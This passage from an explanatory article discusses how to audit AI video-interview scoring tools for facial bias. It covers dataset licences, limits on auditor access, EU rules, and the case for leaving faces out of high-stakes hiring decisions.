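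Licences also rule out some of the best photographs. Gulati and colleagues used portraits from the Chicago Face Database and FACES, which both prohibit use with models that a tester can reach only through a company's interface, because of privacy and data protection concerns. They also report that GPT-4 often declined to answer when a prompt contained a single face. Computer-generated faces avoid the licence problem but may introduce the generator's stereotypes. Recruiting volunteers who consent to this use costs more, but it gives the auditor real video stills, which resemble the tool's normal input more closely than studio portraits do.

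A vendor may show an outside auditor only the final ranking. The auditor can't see refusals, the prompt or the size of a change in score, and has to infer preferences from changes in rank. The European Union's 2026 regulation may help, because it requires the provider of a high-risk tool and the company that supplies its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. But this right belongs to the provider, so an independent auditor would depend on the provider's cooperation.

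### Leaving the face out

Removing the picture would make much of this testing unnecessary. A model that never sees a face can't favour its shape, its attractiveness or some other visible feature that no auditor thought to test. This is the strongest reason to follow Lehr and colleagues' advice to withhold faces from high-stakes decisions.

Leaving out the picture doesn't remove every source of bias. A transcript may contain the applicant's name, and ways of speaking can suggest class or origin. The recruiter will also see the applicant's face at the interview. The remaining text still needs an audit, but text is simpler to audit than pictures because an auditor can change a name without altering anything else.

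Some uses of a camera are harder to replace. An employer may need to confirm that the person answering is the applicant, but separate software can do that without passing the picture to the scoring model. For a deaf applicant who answers in sign language, facial expressions are part of the grammar, so the employer would need an interpreter or a written translation. Some jobs involve visual skills, such as presenting on television. The European Commission gives the example of a system that uses cameras to measure the eyesight and reaction speed of would-be pilots. For such jobs, the tool should measure the specific skill instead of giving a general score based on the whole picture.

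An employer can test whether the picture adds anything by scoring past applicants with and without it. If both sets of scores predict hired applicants' later performance equally well, there is little reason to keep the picture. If the scores with pictures predict better, the employer should check how performance was measured, because a manager who rates attractive employees more highly would make a biased tool look accurate.
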